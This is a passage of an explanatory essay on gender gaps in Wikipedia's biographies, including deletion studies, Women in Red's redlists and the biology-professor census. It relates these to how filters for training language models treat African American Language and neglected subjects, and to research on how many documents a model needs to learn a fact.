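Here $\lambda_0(t)$ is the baseline rate for articles of that age, and each $X$ is a characteristic such as the subject's gender. The model therefore compares articles of the same age, such as two-week-old articles with other two-week-old articles. It also controls for whether the subject was living, recently dead or historical, and for how old Wikipedia was when the article appeared. The coefficient for being a woman was 0.23, and $e^{0.23}$ is about 1.26, so editors nominated women's biographies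 at a rate about 26% higher than men's.

In the debates that followed, administrators deleted 45.9% of the women's biographies and 52.4% of the men's. Multiplying the rates for the two steps gives women's biographies a roughly 10% higher risk of deletion than men's, a much smaller gap than Tripodi's raw figures imply.

Women's biographies have been nominated for deletion at a higher rate than men's since 2006, years before the large campaigns to add more of them began. Articles written by beginners at edit-a-thons therefore can't fully explain the difference. But Huq and Ciampaglia did not measure how well each article was written or sourced, so such differences could still explain part of the 26%. Their sample also included a deleted biography only if its title matched a person in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, so it probably omits many deleted articles on obscure people.

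Mergers and redirects showed a wider difference. When a debate ended with a woman's biography folded into another article, that article was a man's biography about 20% of the time. When a man's biography was folded into another article, that article was a woman's biography less than 2% of the time. Huq and Ciampaglia shuffled the destinations at random 1,000 times and found that the larger number of men's biographies did not explain the pattern. Readers can still find the names of women whose articles were folded into men's biographies, but only within those biographies.

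Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi (2023), in *"Too Soon" to Count?*, looked for bias in editors' decisions about which biographies to keep. They took 843 academics whose biographies editors had nominated for deletion from 2017 to 2020 and scored each one's online presence, based mainly on mentions in the news. White men whose articles survived had significantly higher scores than white men whose articles did not. They found no significant difference for white women or academics of colour, and concluded that editors apply the notability rules unequally.

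XOR'easter makes two strong objections. The first is that the groups differed greatly in size, with 419 white men but only 69 women of colour, and a large difference within a small group can still fail to reach statistical significance. The gap in median scores between kept and deleted biographies was larger for women of colour than for white men. The second is that editors don't judge academics by online presence. Wikipedia's guidance warns against counting search results, and citations in paywalled journals barely show up in such a score. XOR'easter belongs to the community under criticism and calls for a retraction, but both objections hold regardless, which makes the study poor evidence for either side.

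### Whether Wikipedia only mirrors its sources

After the Strickland affair, Katherine Maher, then head of the Wikimedia Foundation, wrote that Wikipedia's problem reflected a much larger one in the real world. Quartz also treated the case as a lesson about gender bias in the media. XOR'easter argues that Wikipedia can only be as free of sexism as the academic and journalistic institutions it builds on.

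Even if every editor applied the rules perfectly, Wikipedia would not reflect press coverage proportionally, because notability is a threshold. Suppose two groups contain equally many scientists, and press coverage in each follows an exponential distribution, with many people who get little and a few who get a lot. One group averages four articles per person and the other averages two. If a biography requires at least eight articles, then $e^{-8/4}$, or 13.5%, of the first group qualifies, but only $e^{-8/2}$, or 1.8%, of the second. A twofold difference in average coverage produces about a sevenfold difference in the number of people who qualify for biographies. The numbers are invented, but any high threshold tends to have this effect when the two distributions have similar shapes.

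So the mirror view can be right about where the bias starts and still understate how the rules affect it. It is harder to establish whether editors add bias of their own. According to Huq, Shaw and colleagues (2019), in *Special issue on gender gap and gender bias research*, Adams, Brückner and Naslund found that women and nonwhite sociologists in the US were less likely to have articles than scholars of similar citation impact. This finding may not count against the mirror view, because two scholars with equal citations may have had very different amounts of press coverage. In the survey of German professors, press coverage predicted who had an article, but publications did not. None of these studies compared men and women with equally good sources, which would be needed to settle the question.

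Adams and colleagues also found that articles about women academics were no more likely to be deleted. They tentatively concluded that women are missing mainly because nobody writes articles about them. The later deletion studies qualify this conclusion but don't overturn it. A 10% higher risk of deletion burdens the volunteers who write women's biographies, but it is too small to explain why fewer than a fifth of biographies are about women.

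Looser rules would help people whose sources fall just short, but not people who have no sources. Angela Fan, a researcher at Meta, and Claire Gardent encountered this limit in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (2022). They built a program that searches the web for material about a person and writes a biography section by section, with citations. They also collected about 1,500 biographies of women and compared the program's performance on them with its performance on biographies in general, to see how much the available evidence mattered. Although the program applied no notability rule, it did worse on the women, about whom the web has less material.

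A better model would write better prose from the same pages, but it would still have nothing reliable to add beyond what they cover. The University of Edinburgh's *Creating Secondary Sources to Support Diversity on Wikipedia* advises people to start earlier, by publishing reliable secondary sources about neglected subjects so that a Wikipedia article has something to cite. It estimates that an article needs three or four such sources. For a developer, the equivalent would be paying people to write new text, because adjusting a filter can't create any.

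### How a web page gets into the training text

Developers of English-language models usually begin by using a small classifier to estimate the probability that each page is in English, and they drop pages that fall below a minimum. FineWeb, a large open collection from 2024, used a minimum of 0.65. English pages written in dialect or mixed with other languages tend to get lower probabilities.

Deduplication compares pages by their short runs of words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs on two pages, their similarity is

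$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is the share of all the runs that appear on both. When the similarity is above a limit, such as 0.75, the program keeps one page and drops the other. This removes a lot of spam. It can also remove pages that differ only in the facts that matter, such as directory entries for two rural clinics that share all their wording except the name and address.

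To build a quality filter, a developer trains a classifier to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary web text. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the filter for Google's PaLM model this way in *Data Caricatures*. They took 250,000 good examples in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The ordinary examples came from Common Crawl.

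Their classifier was of a kind called fastText, which turns each word into a list of numbers and averages the lists over the page. If $\bar v$ is the average for a page, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \bar v + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and the word vectors until good examples score near 1 and ordinary ones near 0. The classifier learns only which words and short phrases are typical of the good examples, so its score doesn't measure whether a statement is true.

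The developer then has to decide what score is high enough. A simple choice is to keep the top tenth of pages. OpenAI used a random rule for GPT-3, so that a few low-scoring pages would survive. Under that rule, a page with score $s$ stays with probability $(2-s)^{-9}$:

| Score | Chance of staying |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% |

The rule has no hard cutoff, but it is nearly as severe as one. A page that scores 0.8 is about 38 times as likely to stay as a page that scores 0.2. Moderate differences in score between two kinds of writing can therefore become large differences in how much of each ends up in the training text, much as a notability threshold magnifies differences in press coverage.

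*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) applied a reconstruction of the GPT-3 quality filter to articles from US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. The filter's scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim. *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) ran ten filters on websites whose creators had described themselves, drawing on 10.3 million such descriptions. Some quality filters mostly selected for topic, and language filters missed English pages from some parts of the world.

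*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites Gururangan's study as evidence that developers' values can enter a model through the way they define quality.

### Sixteen filters and African American Language

In a broader test, Deas and colleagues compared how 16 filters treated African American Language (AAL) and the mainstream English associated with white Americans. AAL is a variety of English that many African Americans speak, and it has its own consistent grammar. For example, "he be driving" means he habitually drives.

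Deas and colleagues took their test pages from RedPajama-v2, a large pool of lightly filtered web text. They used a classifier to pick out pages with at least an 80% probability of being African American Language (AAL), and took an equal number of pages in mainstream English. They then ran both sets through each filter. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language and toxicity filters, gave the AAL pages lower average scores.

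However, some of the test pages labelled as AAL may be mislabelled. Three AAL speakers read a sample of pages that the same classifier had labelled as AAL in another collection, C4, and often disagreed with the label. Even among pages to which the classifier gave a probability of 80% or more, the speakers found AAL features in less than a third. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. A good filter should reject those, so some of the apparent bias against AAL may be justified rejection of spam. The AAL pages were also shorter, averaging about 510 words against 785, which may have affected some scores.

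C4's makers used a simpler filter, removing every page that contained a word from a list of banned terms. Based on Deas and colleagues' page counts, this removed about 8% of all pages but 37% of the pages labelled as AAL. Some of that was intentional, since AAL speakers judged many of the removed texts inappropriate. The filter also changed which features of the dialect remained. Sentences that omit the verb "to be", as in "he running", were the most common AAL feature before the filter and much less common after it.

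The same counts allow a rough before-and-after comparison for a newer type of filter. FineWeb-Edu contains the FineWeb pages that a classifier, trained on ratings by the language model Llama 3, rated as educational. About 0.03% of FineWeb's pages were in AAL, compared with 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, about 30 times less. People rarely write textbooks in AAL, so any filter that selects educational pages should sharply reduce its share, but a model trained on the result would still get almost no examples of the dialect.

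Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural AAL conversation above song lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are rare online. The AAL that is available online is often a poor substitute. At least 12% of the AAL pages in C4 overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. The readers judged that 51% of the pages with AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and some came from companies' social media accounts. Loosening the filters alone would let in more of this material. Wikipedia's editors face the same difficulty when they relax a rule and find that the sources are still missing.

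### When Wikipedia is the model of good text

A filter that learns from Wikipedia can pass on Wikipedia's gaps, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal amounts of Wikipedia and ordinary web text, and the topic of a page is all that the classifier can detect. If a topic makes up a share $p_W$ of Wikipedia and a share $p_C$ of the web, the best possible score for a page on that topic is

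$$s = \frac{p_W}{p_W + p_C}.$$

A topic that makes up 0.4% of the web but only 0.1% of Wikipedia gets a score of 0.2. A topic with those shares reversed gets 0.8. Under the GPT-3 rule, pages on the second topic would be 38 times as likely to stay, whatever their quality. Because Wikipedia neglects the first topic, the filter would also remove most of the other sources from which a model might have learned about it.

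But the formula only measures how Wikipedia's coverage differs from the web's. If Rwandan politics makes up the same tiny share of both, its pages score 0.5, the same as the average topic, and the filter leaves the gap unchanged. The subjects at risk are those that people write about a lot online but Wikipedia's editors neglect or reject, such as local businesses, hobbies and people without press coverage. A real classifier also responds to style, so a page on a neglected subject can still get through if it reads like an encyclopedia.

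*Data Caricatures* found mixed results, as this reasoning would suggest. Two of the three filters that did not disfavour AAL were trained on Wikipedia, although Wikipedia contains very little AAL. This may be because Wikipedia has thousands of articles on musicians, and many of the supposed AAL pages were full of musicians' names. Other filters with Wikipedia among their examples of good text did disfavour AAL. Since using Wikipedia as the standard does not determine what a filter will disfavour, a developer has to test the filter on the subjects in question.

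Developers of several newer filters have replaced Wikipedia with other standards, such as the educational ratings from Llama 3, answers written for a chatbot, and explanations from a Reddit forum. Wikipedia's gaps no longer affect these filters directly, but they can still do so indirectly when a language model supplies the ratings, because that model has probably trained on Wikipedia too.

### A deletion leaves a record

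When Wikipedia's editors delete an article, the log records who deleted it, when and why, and the debate stays online. Bayer used these records to establish that the 2014 deletion of Strickland's biography was about copyright. XOR'easter used them to correct Lemieux and colleagues, who had written that editors deleted the article on Clarice Phelps, a nuclear chemist, three times in a week. The log showed one deletion in February 2019 and two in April. Editors restored the article for good in February 2020.

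People can also recreate deleted articles. Editors deleted an article on the poet Tonya Foster in 2017, and someone recreated it without objection in 2020, after her career had progressed. Huq and Ciampaglia found 28,244 biographies that editors had recreated after deletion. Contesting a deletion takes time, and some of the Women in Red editors whom Tripodi interviewed avoid the debates because they find them hostile. They can still improve the article while others debate whether to delete it.

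Someone whose web page is filtered out gets no such opportunity. The page stays online, with no sign that a classifier gave it 0.2 instead of 0.8. Researchers can reconstruct some of these decisions for open collections, as Deas and colleagues did by comparing C4 with and without its list of banned words. They can't do this for GPT-4o or Llama 3, because those models' training text is not public. If a filter dropped the only detailed page about a Rwandan politician, the page's author would get no notice to respond to, and the developer probably wouldn't know either.

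## Campaigns to write the missing articles

Fairer reviewing doesn't help a person nobody has written about. Adams, Brückner and Naslund tentatively concluded that so few women academics had articles mainly because nobody had written them, and Women in Red works on much the same assumption. Its volunteers look for women who have no article and write one. They have done this for more than ten years and published their counts along the way, so outsiders can check their progress.

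### How Women in Red works

The work starts from lists of missing women, which members call redlists. There are hundreds of them, sorted by occupation, nationality or theme. According to the project page of Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red, members compile them from five kinds of source:

- volunteers' own suggestions, as in the list for crafts
- automatic searches of Wikidata, as in the list of herpetologists
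- reference books, such as the *Encyclopédie Larousse*
- websites, such as the BBC's 100 Women
- international library records of names

Each source misses different people. A search of Wikidata finds only women who already have an entry there, and a reference book contains only those its editors chose. These omissions matter less for a worklist than for a baseline, because a worklist only has to contain enough people who probably qualify for an article. If a baseline doesn't represent the whole population fairly, the measured gap will be wrong.

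A name on a redlist is only a candidate for an article, and the volunteer still has to find sources. But the list shows who is missing, which is hard to notice otherwise. It also suits volunteers' tendency to write about whatever interests them, since someone who likes reptiles can start with the herpetologists.

Members also run online events with new themes each month and help organise edit-a-thons. Beginners can ask for help without joining the project on its discussion page, where more than 1,200 editors have left over 34,000 comments. Bots post declined drafts and articles proposed for deletion so that experienced members can add better sources. In mid-March 2026 the page listed 91 articles in deletion debates.

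Another bot lists each month's new biographies of women. It identifies them by the gender recorded in Wikidata, so it includes every new biography of a woman, whoever wrote it. The monthly totals therefore cover English Wikipedia as a whole, not just the project's own output.

### What ten years of additions did to the share

In October 2014, 15.53% of the biographies on English Wikipedia were about women. By 14 March 2026 the share was 20.32%, or 430,722 out of 2,119,863. (Yunus and colleagues' figure of about 17% comes from a dataset less than half that size.) The project's yearly statistics show how the share moved:

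| Year | Biographies of women added | All biographies added | Women's share of additions | Women's share of all biographies at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 21,654 | 76,441 | 28.3% | 17.4% |
| 2019 | 25,113 | 104,982 | 23.9% | 18.2% |
| 2021 | 23,817 | 87,390 | 27.3% | 19.1% |
| 2023 | 16,944 | 57,632 | 29.4% | 19.7% |
| 2025 | 18,164 | 64,114 | 28.3% | 20.3% |

Women's share of the additions was 28% in both 2017 and 2025. Their overall share is still rising only because it is lower, at 20%, and the annual gain has slowed from 0.58 percentage points in 2017 to 0.26 in 2025.

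Some arithmetic shows how hard the total is to move. Let $W$ be the number of women's biographies, $N$ the number of all biographies and $s$ the target share. If editors added only biographies of women, the number they would need is

$$x = \frac{sN - W}{1 - s}.$$

Based on the March 2026 figures, raising women's share of biographies to 25% would take about 132,000 new biographies of women, and raising it to 50% would take about 1.26 million. At the 2025 rate of 18,164 a year, it would take roughly 7 years to reach 25% and 69 years to reach 50%, assuming no new biographies of men were added.

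In practice, people will also keep writing biographies of men, which makes the outlook much worse. If additions continue at the 2025 rate and mix, women's share of biographies will take about 46 years to reach 25% and can never pass 28.3%. To reach 25% within ten years, women would have to make up about 40% of new biographies.

It is uncertain how much of the rise the campaigns caused. Between September 2015 and the end of 2025, the count of women's biographies grew by 221,190. Women had 15.8% of all biographies at the start, and if they had made up the same share of the additions, the growth would have been about 93,000 smaller. But women's share of new biographies had been rising since 2001, so some of those 93,000 would probably have appeared without the campaigns. The early counts are also unreliable. The counting tool found 1.30 million biographies in September 2015, but a research paper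 had counted 1.45 million a year earlier. Some of the biographies counted as new over the next two years were therefore probably old ones that the tool had missed.

The overall share also hides a large difference between sport and everything else. Andrew Gray, whose 2023 analysis the project page reproduces, counted biographies of living people by decade of birth, with and without athletes:

| Born in | Women's share, all biographies | Women's share without athletes |
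|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 21.1% | 24.7% |
| 1970s | 25.2% | 33.7% |
| 1980s | 25.1% | 42.7% |
| 1990s | 24.5% | 50.5% |

Athletes account for about 85% of the biographies of people born in the 1990s, and only a fifth of those athletes are women. The rest of that generation's biographies are already balanced between men and women. Among people born in the 1950s, leaving out athletes hardly changes the share of women. A campaign to raise the overall share of women quickly would write about sportswomen, while one to address the least balanced generations outside sport would write about older women.

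Critics can also quote a public count. In October 2026 the British broadcaster Sandi Toksvig called Wikipedia "patronising and deeply biased", according to *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia’s gender gap* (2026). The article gives the Wikimedia Foundation's estimate that only 19% of biographies are about women. Toksvig is raising money for Mappa Mundi, a separate digital atlas of neglected knowledge developed with the University of Cambridge. A separate collection can set its own rules for what to include, but it also has to find readers.

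### Biology professors, before and after

The clearest evidence that campaigns changed coverage comes from a much smaller group. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar listed every tenured or tenure-track biology professor at 146 US research universities in 2024, 2,104 women and 3,721 men. They then searched English Wikipedia for each one by hand, as Dolan (2026), in *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*, describes. They found biographies of 197 women and 278 men. The news site WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers...* (2026) gives the results by rank:

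| Rank | Women with a biography | Men with a biography |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Associate professor | 3.13% | 0.87% |
| Full professor | 19.42% | 12.66% |
| All ranks | 9.36% | 7.47% |

Overall, women are 25% more likely than men to have a biography, but this understates the difference between women and men of the same rank, because nearly all the biographies are of full professors and only 30% of full professors are women. Among full professors, women are 53% more likely than men to have one. If women had held the three ranks in the same proportions as men, nearly 12% of them would have had biographies.

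Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar also used the date each article appeared to reconstruct earlier years. Men were ahead until 2018. The two groups had similar chances from 2019 to 2021, according to Hawaii Science Monitor (2026), and women moved ahead in 2022.

This history covers only people who still held their posts in 2024, so it leaves out professors who had a biography in 2014 and have since retired. Some of the women were probably too junior in 2014 to qualify, and would have gained articles as their careers advanced even without a campaign. That could explain part of the catching up, but it is a poor explanation for the lead, because the women in the census are still more junior on average than the men.

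Bayer and Czarking0 also report, based on the page histories, that editors affiliated with Women in Red created 78 of the 163 women's biographies that date from 2015 or later. Editors from a related project, Women Scientists, created 16, but 14 of those were by people who belonged to both projects. Students on university courses created 13.

Without the 78 articles, only 119 of the 2,104 women (5.7%) would have biographies, and men would still be ahead. The project can take credit for at most those 78, since other editors might have written some of them later. That is still a much better estimate than the total for English Wikipedia allows, because someone checked who wrote each article.

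### Overshoot or selection

A campaign that keeps adding articles about one group could end up covering it too generously. The biology results may look like a case of this, partly because, among professors with biographies, the women had fewer publications, fewer citations and shorter careers than the men. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar take this as a sign that men now need a stronger research record to get an article.

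Women's lower averages alone don't show that editors held them to a different threshold. Women in US biology departments publish less per year than men and receive fewer citations, according to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Publish Less and Are Cited Fewer Times Than Their Male Peers* (2026). If editors applied the same threshold to everyone, the women above it would probably still have lower averages than the men above it.

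Comparing people with similar records is more informative. The researchers sorted the professors into 13 groups by h-index, a measure of output and citations (an h-index of 40 means 40 papers with at least 40 citations each). Women and men were equally likely to have a biography in the groups with the lowest scores, but women were significantly more likely to have one in the nine groups with higher scores. Women were also more likely to have a biography at the 100 highest-ranked universities, while there was no clear difference at the other 46.

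So a woman is now more likely to have an article than a man with the same h-index, at least among well-cited professors. Whether editors have overcorrected depends on how many of these professors qualify under Wikipedia's guideline for academics, which nobody checked. If 30% of full professors qualify, editors have covered at most about two-thirds of the eligible women and two-fifths of the eligible men, and the obvious remedy is to write about more men. If only 10% qualify, Wikipedia has too many articles about both, and more of the surplus is about women.

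Citation counts may also understate women's work. Alvarez-Ponce notes that women receive fewer citations than men who have published the same number of papers and started in the same year. If that reflects bias among the scientists doing the citing, a woman with the same h-index as a man tends to have the stronger record, and the apparent advantage for women is partly a measurement error.

The most likely explanation seems to be how the campaign's editors chose their subjects. People who work from lists of notable women will mostly pick eminent ones, which would explain why the census found the extra articles among senior and highly cited professors at leading universities. Page views are also consistent with this. After adjusting for rank, affiliation, seniority and research output, Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar found no difference between women's and men's biographies in views or edits. If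 the volunteers had been adding people of little interest, those articles would probably have drawn fewer readers.

Researchers could do much to settle the question by applying the guideline's eight criteria to a random sample of professors, some with articles and some without, while keeping the names hidden.

This may not hold outside biology. Dolan mentions earlier analyses of sociology, economics and physics in which men were roughly twice as likely as women to have a Wikipedia biography.

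### What two campaigns changed and what they left alone

Women in Red works mostly online. Art+Feminism and 500 Women Scientists, a non-profit that supports women in science, hold edit-a-thons in places such as libraries, museums and universities. Langrock and González-Bailón (2022), in *Gender Divide in Wikipedia*, evaluated these two campaigns using more than 11,000 biographies. Participants had created or edited about 3,000 of them. The other 8,000 covered men in the same professions, and women and men in sport and politics, where neither campaign was active.

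Ladyzhensky reports in *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time*, an account for the researchers' university, that the campaigns' biographies were more extensive than the comparison articles and averaged more views than either men's biographies or those of other women. Only 250 of the campaigns' biographies, about one in twelve, were entirely new. The edit-a-thons mostly expanded thin coverage that already existed, so a count of new articles would miss most of what they did.

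The result for page views needs some caution because participants chose whom to write about, and they may have chosen women whom many people were already looking up. The study compares articles they picked with articles they didn't, so it can't separate the effect of the editing from the effect of the choice.

The campaigns did much less to integrate the articles into the rest of Wikipedia. Their biographies had fewer infoboxes than the comparison articles, and the infoboxes were less complete for women. Other articles, such as those on a scientist's mentor or institution, also mentioned women less often. Readers who follow links between pages are therefore less likely to reach an article about a woman artist than one about a man. Such links bring in an estimated 20% of Wikipedia's traffic, so articles about women lose a meaningful number of readers.

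An edit-a-thon participant can write a biography on a single page, but to connect it to other articles they have to find a dozen more pages where the person belongs and edit each one. Someone with one afternoon and a target of one new article will tend to stop at the biography. Langrock and González-Bailón recommend that campaigns also add infoboxes and links.

For training a model, the links matter more than the infoboxes, because the conversion to plain text often drops infoboxes along with other tables. A sentence about a chemist in the article on her laboratory is usually kept, and it gives the model a second document that mentions her.

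### Newcomers and the India pilot

Edit-a-thons are also meant to recruit editors, but they are less successful at that. Most people who make their first edit at an event don't become regular contributors. Organisers' figures can obscure this. The 22 indicators in Wikimedia UK's *WMUK Quarterly Performance Report 2016/17* include 896 newly registered editors and about 19,000 hours of volunteering over the year, but not how many of those editors were still editing six months later.

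Better training may not solve the problem. Minguillón, a researcher at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, reports that difficulty with the software doesn't seem to keep women from editing, while time spent on unpaid care work does. An event can teach someone to use the editor in an hour, but it doesn't give them more time to edit. Hill and Shaw's trial of welcoming practices also suggests this, since the practices had little effect on whether newcomers stayed.

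Much of the new material comes from people who keep writing articles for years. The physicist Jess Wade has created more than 2,000, mostly about women in science, according to Scientific American's *This Researcher Is on a Crusade to Correct Wikipedia’s Gender Imbalance*. That is eight times as many as the new entries Langrock and González-Bailón found from the two campaigns they studied.

Large events work best when experienced editors do much of the work. On 8 December 2016, the BBC and Wikimedia UK held an edit-a-thon with Women in Red, with a main event in London that drew 125 people. Hundreds took part around the world, many of them first-time editors, and they created or improved nearly a thousand articles about women that day. Women in Red's volunteers contributed more than 500 new biographies to the campaign.

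A pilot in India went wrong for lack of that kind of support. In 2011 the Wikimedia Foundation extended its student editing programme to colleges in Pune, where the organisers recruited far more writers than Wikipedia's existing editors could check. Many of the students pasted copyrighted text into articles faster than volunteers could find and remove it, and the Foundation ended the pilot the same year. Students elsewhere have made useful additions, including the 13 biology biographies, so student editing itself was not the problem.

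A developer who buys or commissions text in bulk faces the same limit. Deduplication will automatically catch much of the kind of copying that Wikipedia's volunteers in 2011 had to find largely by hand. It won't catch original text that is wrong, so somebody still has to read a sample, and that person's time limits how fast the developer can add text.

### Welsh Wikipedia reaches a majority

Adding the same number of biographies of women raises their share much more in a small encyclopedia. In June 2016, 32% of the biographies on Welsh Wikipedia were about women. By mid-December the share was 53%, with 9,312 biographies of women and 8,123 of men. Wikimedia UK's *The Welsh Gender Equilibrium* (2016) describes this as a first for any Wikipedia with more than 10,000 articles.

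The starting share implies that volunteers added at least about 5,500 biographies of women in that time. Wikimedia UK credits a group of newly trained volunteers, who worked on 1,264 articles about women botanists and 6,258 about artists. English Wikipedia gained more than three times as many women's biographies in 2025 as Welsh Wikipedia needed, and women's share of its biographies rose by a quarter of a percentage point.

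Most Welsh speakers are women, and so are most of the people with biographies on the Welsh Wikipedia, but its readers were still mostly men. Johnson, Lemmerich and colleagues (2020) cite this in *Global gender differences in Wikipedia readership* as evidence that closing content gaps is "not a panacea". In a comment on Wikimedia UK's announcement, one reader reported a quick count in which the men's biographies received about twice as much attention as the women's.

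This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the readership figures date from 2017, only months after the balance changed. Readers had little time to notice, and women who speak Welsh may not have wanted to look up the thousands of articles on botanists and artists. The Welsh case shows that correcting one measure can leave another unchanged, but it doesn't show that content has no effect on who reads.

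Johnson and colleagues' own survey suggests that content has some effect. In 2019 they asked 65,031 readers of 14 language editions about themselves and linked the answers to the pages each reader had viewed. About two-thirds of readers were men, and no edition had a majority of women. But in 7 of the 16 surveys, women were more likely than men to read biographies of women, and the other 9 found no significant difference. More such biographies would at least serve the women who already read Wikipedia.

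### What a data curator can copy

The redlist is the most useful thing to copy. An aim such as "more text about African politics" is hard to act on and even harder to check. With a list of every cabinet minister in Rwanda since 1994, a curator can search the training collection for each name, find the ministers with few or no documents, and look for sources about them. The names should come from somewhere other than the training text, such as a government register or a library catalogue, or the list will have the same gaps as the collection.

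Some tools that suggest articles to Wikipedia's editors rank them by page views. Johnson and colleagues estimate that men generate about 72% of those views, and warn that such rankings can favour the subjects men read about. Ranking the gaps in a language model's knowledge by how often users ask about them carries a similar risk, because people who have found a model useless for questions about their country may have stopped asking.

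Wikipedia's record also suggests that steady effort works better than a single drive. Editors added about 46,000 biographies of men in 2025, so a one-off burst of women's biographies would soon have lost its effect on women's share of biographies. Similarly, when a developer builds a new training collection from a fresh crawl of the web, the crawl again brings in mostly the usual subjects, and a set of added documents helps only if someone includes it again.

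A developer can raise a neglected subject's share of the training text by repeating documents about it or using fewer documents on crowded subjects, whereas Women in Red can't delete men's biographies to raise the percentage about women. Reaching a given share is therefore far easier for a developer than the Wikipedia arithmetic implies, although a subject's share of the text is not the same as what the model knows about it.

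Publishing a count is also worth copying, with three changes. The count should show current additions separately from the accumulated total, because on Wikipedia current additions stayed flat for years while the total kept rising. It should separate any category big enough to dominate, as athletes do on Wikipedia. It should also record who or what produced each addition, since this detail made the biology result informative.

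A curator can't learn from the Wikipedia record whether added documents will change a model's answers. Finding out requires counting the model's correct answers after training, and no edit-a-thon has produced such a count.

Researchers also cannot tell from the record exactly what would have happened without the campaigns, because volunteers chose their subjects and nobody left a comparable group untouched. A curator could run a better test by splitting a worklist at random, adding documents for one half, and testing the trained model on both. Closely connected people should stay in the same half, because a document about one minister will often mention several others.

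## How much text a model needs to learn a missing fact

A model trained on a Wikipedia article about a Rwandan minister can still get every question about the minister wrong, even though a reader could find the answers in the article. The number of documents a model needs to learn a fact depends on the model's size, the rest of its training data and how the documents are written.

### Recall rises with the number of documents

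In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest model whose training text they could search was BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion parameters (weights). It correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

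The researchers read a sample of 300 counted documents, and only a third had enough information to answer the question. Ten counted documents therefore include about three useful ones.

To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model was already bad at them. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with few documents, so those questions weren't simply harder.

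For a curator, the result for the rare questions matters most, because it suggests that going from no documents to a handful does little for a model of that size. Adding another general collection probably won't help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections, including Wikipedia and several sets of web text, and found that questions with few relevant documents in one collection tended to have few in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). Someone has to look for the missing subjects specifically, as Women in Red does with its redlists.

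Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) counted mentions more carefully in *LMEnt*. They trained small models on English Wikipedia alone and tracked every mention of each subject, including indirect ones such as "the team" or "he". The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the subject's page views did. As the models grew from 170 million to 1 billion parameters, they learned more of the facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but almost no more of the rarer ones. Among common facts, the largest model was also right more often when the passages used full names instead of pronouns or descriptions. This is only a correlation, but curators can easily write names out in full.

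Names from neglected places may need the extra help. Badhe and colleagues explain that software for splitting text into tokens tends to keep common English words whole but break rare names into several fragments, which a model must learn to combine.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of published works to narrow ones with fewer than 50, and used an automated system to check whether the references were real. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the best fit was

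$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of works on the topic and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation. In a straight-line version, ten times as many works raised quality by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 within one family of models, Llama.

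The curve is steepest in the middle, so extra text should help most with subjects that a model already gets partly right. But the task is also easier for topics with more published works, because the model has more famous references to choose from. The 0.08 figure is therefore a poor guide to what a curator would gain by adding documents about one person.

### A threshold in the training mixture

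These results are averages over many questions, so they can't show whether a model learns a given fact gradually or suddenly. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, using invented people so that no other document could contain information about them.

Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Sentence templates turned these into a biography of about 100 tokens, with five possible wordings for each fact and the facts in a new order every time. The researchers mixed the biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the result. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "birthplace is", and checked whether it produced the right city.

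When the training text included biographies of 320,000 people, a 70-million-parameter model memorised almost nothing if the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million people, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy was still near zero when the share was 30%, but reached 80% when the share was 40%. Gu and colleagues also found a threshold for model size. With the mixture fixed, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then quickly climbed above 60%.

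Training for longer made little difference below the threshold. At a 20% share, the researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model sixteen times as long, and accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. In this experiment, how often a fact appeared relative to everything else mattered more than how many times it appeared in total.

### Why the change is sudden

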